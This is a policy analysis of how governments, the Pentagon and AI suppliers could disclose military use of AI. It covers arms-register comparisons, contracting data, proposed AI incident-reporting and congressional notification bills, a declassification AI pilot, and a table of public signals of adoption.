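
### What governments tell each other about weapons

The UN Register of Conventional Arms dates from 1991. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, governments report their imports and exports of small arms and seven categories of major weapons each year. Reports for 2025 were due by 31 May 2026. Governments may also voluntarily report their existing stocks and purchases from their own industry (UNODA, *Note verbale UNROCA Reporting Cycle 2026*, 2026).

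So far 175 states have reported to the Register at least once, but in recent years only about 65 to 80 seem to have reported each year. The largest exporters report fairly consistently, so the Register covers more of the arms trade than those numbers suggest.

A legal duty to report helps, but it does not guarantee that states will report or make their reports public. The Arms Trade Treaty requires its members to report, but only 68% of the 113 states that owed a report for 2024 had submitted one by March 2026, according to *Status of Reporting* (Nijs, 2026). Members must also submit a first report on how they apply the treaty, and 23 of the 94 that had done so kept it from the public.

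The Register would be a poor model for AI because governments may leave out domestic purchases, and the United States and China mostly use models from their own companies. Reports of AI use would also be hard to check. If one country reports selling 40 tanks, the buyer's report should show them too, but no other government has a record of how often a Chinese headquarters uses DeepSeek.

International efforts on military AI have so far concentrated on principles. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly asked governments for their views, but not for figures. More than 50 states have endorsed a declaration on responsible military AI that the United States launched in 2023, which doesn't call for usage figures either. A realistic first exchange between governments might cover rules, such as whether a model may recommend targets and who has to approve them, and give each side a contact for accidents.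 Neither side could verify much of this, but a false statement would carry some risk because a leak or a defector could expose it.

### What the Pentagon and its suppliers could publish

The table compares six possible arrangements.

| Option | What it would reveal | Who would see it | Cost to secrecy | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclassified summary of the Pentagon's AI inventory, with a classified annex | Number of uses by purpose and stage | The public; Congress for the annex | Low, if small numbers are rounded | No known requirement |
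| All OTAs, with final recipients | Purchases, suppliers and amounts | The public | Low to moderate, since an award can hint at a new programme | Partly law, with years to comply |
| Company counts of government customers | Access, including through partners | The public | Low for broad ranges | Voluntary |
| Confidential incident reports, released later | Failures and near misses | Officials, then Congress, then the public | Moderate, since attackers could exploit unfixed flaws | In the House defence bill, without the public release |
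| Cleared outside reviewers | Reliance and effects | The reviewers; the public for a summary | Low to moderate, since more people see secrets | Congress's auditors do some of this |
| Exchanges between states | Rules and broad categories of use | Other governments | Low for rules, high for detailed figures | Principles only |

The Pentagon probably has some of what it would need for the first option. In late 2024 it said it would keep an internal list of AI uses in line with the civilian rules. A law enacted in December 2025 requires a Pentagon team to assess major AI systems by 2028 and then brief Congress, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. The same law requires intelligence agencies to "track and evaluate" how well their AI performs, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions*.

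Suppose the Pentagon published the number of AI uses that support targeting only as one of three ranges (0–9, 10–49, or 50 and over). A rival would learn almost nothing about any one system. But the public would not see a rise from 12 to 45, because both numbers fall in the middle range. Exact totals released two years late would show the increase, though they would be less useful as a warning.

The annex could list which models are inside which systems. Representative Janelle Bynum's amendment to the defence bill, filed with the House Rules Committee (2026), calls for an "artificial intelligence functional bill of materials", a parts list covering commercial models and versions adapted for the department. Cleared officials could use such a list to find where a company's model was in use, but the list would have to stay secret.

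Disclosure of OTAs has advanced furthest. The Stop Secret Spending Act should eventually bring them into USAspending, though perhaps not until 2029. Judging by the comparison in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026), the Senate's version of the fiscal 2027 defence bill would require the department to report them publicly in the same way as other contracts. Researchers would still need the final supplier's name wherever a consortium manager signed the agreement.

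A year earlier, the watchdog group POGO had supported limits on OTAs and more data about them, arguing that "the jury is still out" on whether they produce better results. Other lawmakers want less reporting, and one provision in Field's comparison would eliminate roughly 40 reporting requirements. That may be sensible, because staff can spend a long time on reports that nobody reads, but new requirements could be eliminated the same way in a few years.

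AI companies could disclose some of this themselves. Since 2015, US law has let technology companies publish, in broad ranges such as 0–499, how many national security demands for customer data they receive. An AI developer could similarly report how many agencies use its models and how many classified deployments it has. Anthropic can't read the prompts on Claude Gov, but it presumably knows which customers have paid for it. The count would have to separate direct customers from those served through partners, because Anthropic and Palantir might otherwise both count the same headquarters. A company with only two classified customers might reasonably refuse to give even a range.

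### Reporting failures in confidence

Since 1976, NASA has helped aviation learn from near misses by collecting confidential reports from pilots and others, removing identifying details and publishing many of the reports. The main American proposal for military AI borrows some of this approach.

The House Armed Services Committee's May 2026 draft of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would require the Pentagon to track AI incidents across the department. Soldiers, civilian staff and contractors could report incidents in good faith without fear of punishment. Incidents would include AI behavior that "could have resulted" in significant harm, so a mistake that an officer caught in time could count. For the most serious problems, officials would have to confirm that any fixes were in place before people went on using the system.

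The strike on the school in Minab shows how much incident reporting would depend on interpretation. If Maven recommended the building because a database was out of date, the software arguably worked as its makers intended. One official might record this as a data error and another as an AI incident, especially if staff had expected the software to catch the error. In *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD*, a law firm's briefing, Brown calls the programme "first-of-its-kind" but says most of its details are vague.

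From 2027 to 2031, the department would send Congress a yearly count of reports and a summary of trends, in unclassified form with an optional classified annex. The draft doesn't require anyone to publish the count or the summary. Requiring the summary to be published after a delay of, say, a year would give engineers time to fix flaws before attackers read about them.

On 22 July, the House passed its defence bill, which included the incident programme, by 219 votes to 206. The Senate had failed to open debate on its own version eight days earlier (MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). The Democrats then won both chambers in the midterm elections. In mid-November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future "uncertain and politically complicated". Senator Tim Kaine told reporters he expected it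 to "get resolved at the same time" as defence spending (Defense Daily's *Kaine*). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than six decades, so some version will probably become law, but it may not include the programme.

The House draft would also require the department to update its policies on AI that recommends or "materially influence[s]" decisions about using force. The updated policies would cover software such as Maven, which the autonomous-weapons directive largely does not cover.

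Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, introduced on 2 June, goes further in some ways. The Pentagon would have to notify the House and Senate armed services committees 15 days before it first deployed a category of high-consequence AI, such as software that supports lethal targeting. In an emergency, it could notify them up to 48 hours afterwards. But because the duty applies to a category, replacing Claude with ChatGPT inside Maven might not trigger a new notice.

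Frontier AI suppliers would have to report stolen models, tampering and other security incidents within 72 hours, and newly found flaws or worrying model behaviour within seven days. The Pentagon would then have seven days to tell Congress, so lawmakers would learn of a problem within 10 to 14 days of its discovery. These reports would mostly cover what suppliers find in their own tests and systems. Suppliers that can't see how the military uses their models would be unable to report, for example, an officer's misplaced trust in one.

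Senator Gillibrand wants much closer oversight, but her bill requires no public report either. She accepts part of the case for secrecy, since her bill requires the Pentagon to protect details of vulnerabilities that, "if disclosed publicly, could reasonably be expected to harm national security".

Reviewers with security clearances could examine what counts don't measure, such as whether officers check a model's suggestions. GAO already audits secret programmes and publishes what it can. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, whose members hold clearances, published detailed reports on Section 702 in 2014 and 2023. But an outside reviewer isn't very dependable if the president can dismiss its members. The board lost its quorum in January 2025, when President Trump dismissed its three Democratic members.

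### The declassification pilot

Better rules on disclosure wouldn't help much if officials kept marking harmless documents secret. In his memo of 5 October 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot of AI tools that help officials classify and declassify documents. The Air Force developed the tools, known as the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), and its secretary will run the pilot. A limited version is due by early April 2027. If it works, ACME will become the department's single reference for original classification decisions, ExecutiveGov reported.

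Hundreds of officials now make those decisions. A reviewer who cleared 200 pages a day, 250 days a year, would need 2,800 years to get through the backlog of 140 million pages, so some automation seems unavoidable.

The pilot probably won't reveal much about frontier AI soon, because the backlog is on paper, while most records of chatbot use are recent and digital. Feinberg's main complaint was that poor classification was "trapping vital data in stovepipes", which is a problem for the department's own staff, and he doesn't appear to promise the public more documents in his memo. If the tools learn from past decisions, they may learn to overclassify. To find out, independent testers could run the tools on documents that experts have already agreed how to classify.

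### Six signals available now

Anyone following state use of AI today has to combine imperfect sources. The six below are public, and readers could check them again next year.

| Signal and source | Update frequency | Stage | Recent reading | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI money in the Pentagon's budget request | Yearly | Stated intent | $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure | Congress may refuse, and the computers may run other software |
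| PLA procurement notices that name a model | Daily, but studies arrive months late | Stated intent | Dozens for DeepSeek-based tools in six months | A request doesn't show delivery |
| Obligations to AI developers in SAM.gov | Continuous, after a 90-day delay for the Pentagon | Purchase | $3.5 million from Cyber Command to OpenAI | Omits resellers and classified purchases |
| Models that the Pentagon announces for its networks | Irregular | Access | ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil | An announcement can precede actual access |
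| Officials' weekly user count for GenAI.mil | Irregular | Access and some routine use | More than 2 million in one week | Includes people who are only trying it |
| AI-written share of *PLA Daily* commentary | Monthly, if someone repeats the test | Routine use, for writing | 0.14 in 2026 | Journalists aren't commanders |

Hegseth's promise, quoted by Lawfare, to have leading models "very soon" on "every unclassified and classified network" is a useful test of the panel. The budget request supports the stated intent, but the $46 billion was part of a separate package that relies on a special budget procedure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*, and it may never arrive. The portal's models and weekly users show that the promise has largely been kept for unclassified work. The eight agreements of May 2026 show that the Pentagon arranged a supply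 of models for classified networks, but not how many of those networks have them.

Adding the signals into one score would be a mistake. For example, flat spending alongside rising user numbers might only mean that companies are giving their products away to win customers. Evidence of a change is more convincing when it appears at two stages in unrelated sources. If Cyber Command's renewal became public in January 2027 and a job advertisement then sought an OpenAI engineer for the command, routine use there would be a reasonable guess.

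The panel has no signal for reliance in operations. The *Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness WARP Act* (2026), a bill that U.S. Senator Mark Kelly published in June, would come closest to creating one. It would require the Pentagon to identify the military jobs most vulnerable to "hard-to-recover skill atrophy" because of AI, and to report early findings from controlled experiments. If analysts could no longer do their work without the software, that would be much better evidence of reliance than how often they logged in. The results would go to the congressional defence committees, so outsiders could use them only if the committees or the Pentagon released a version.
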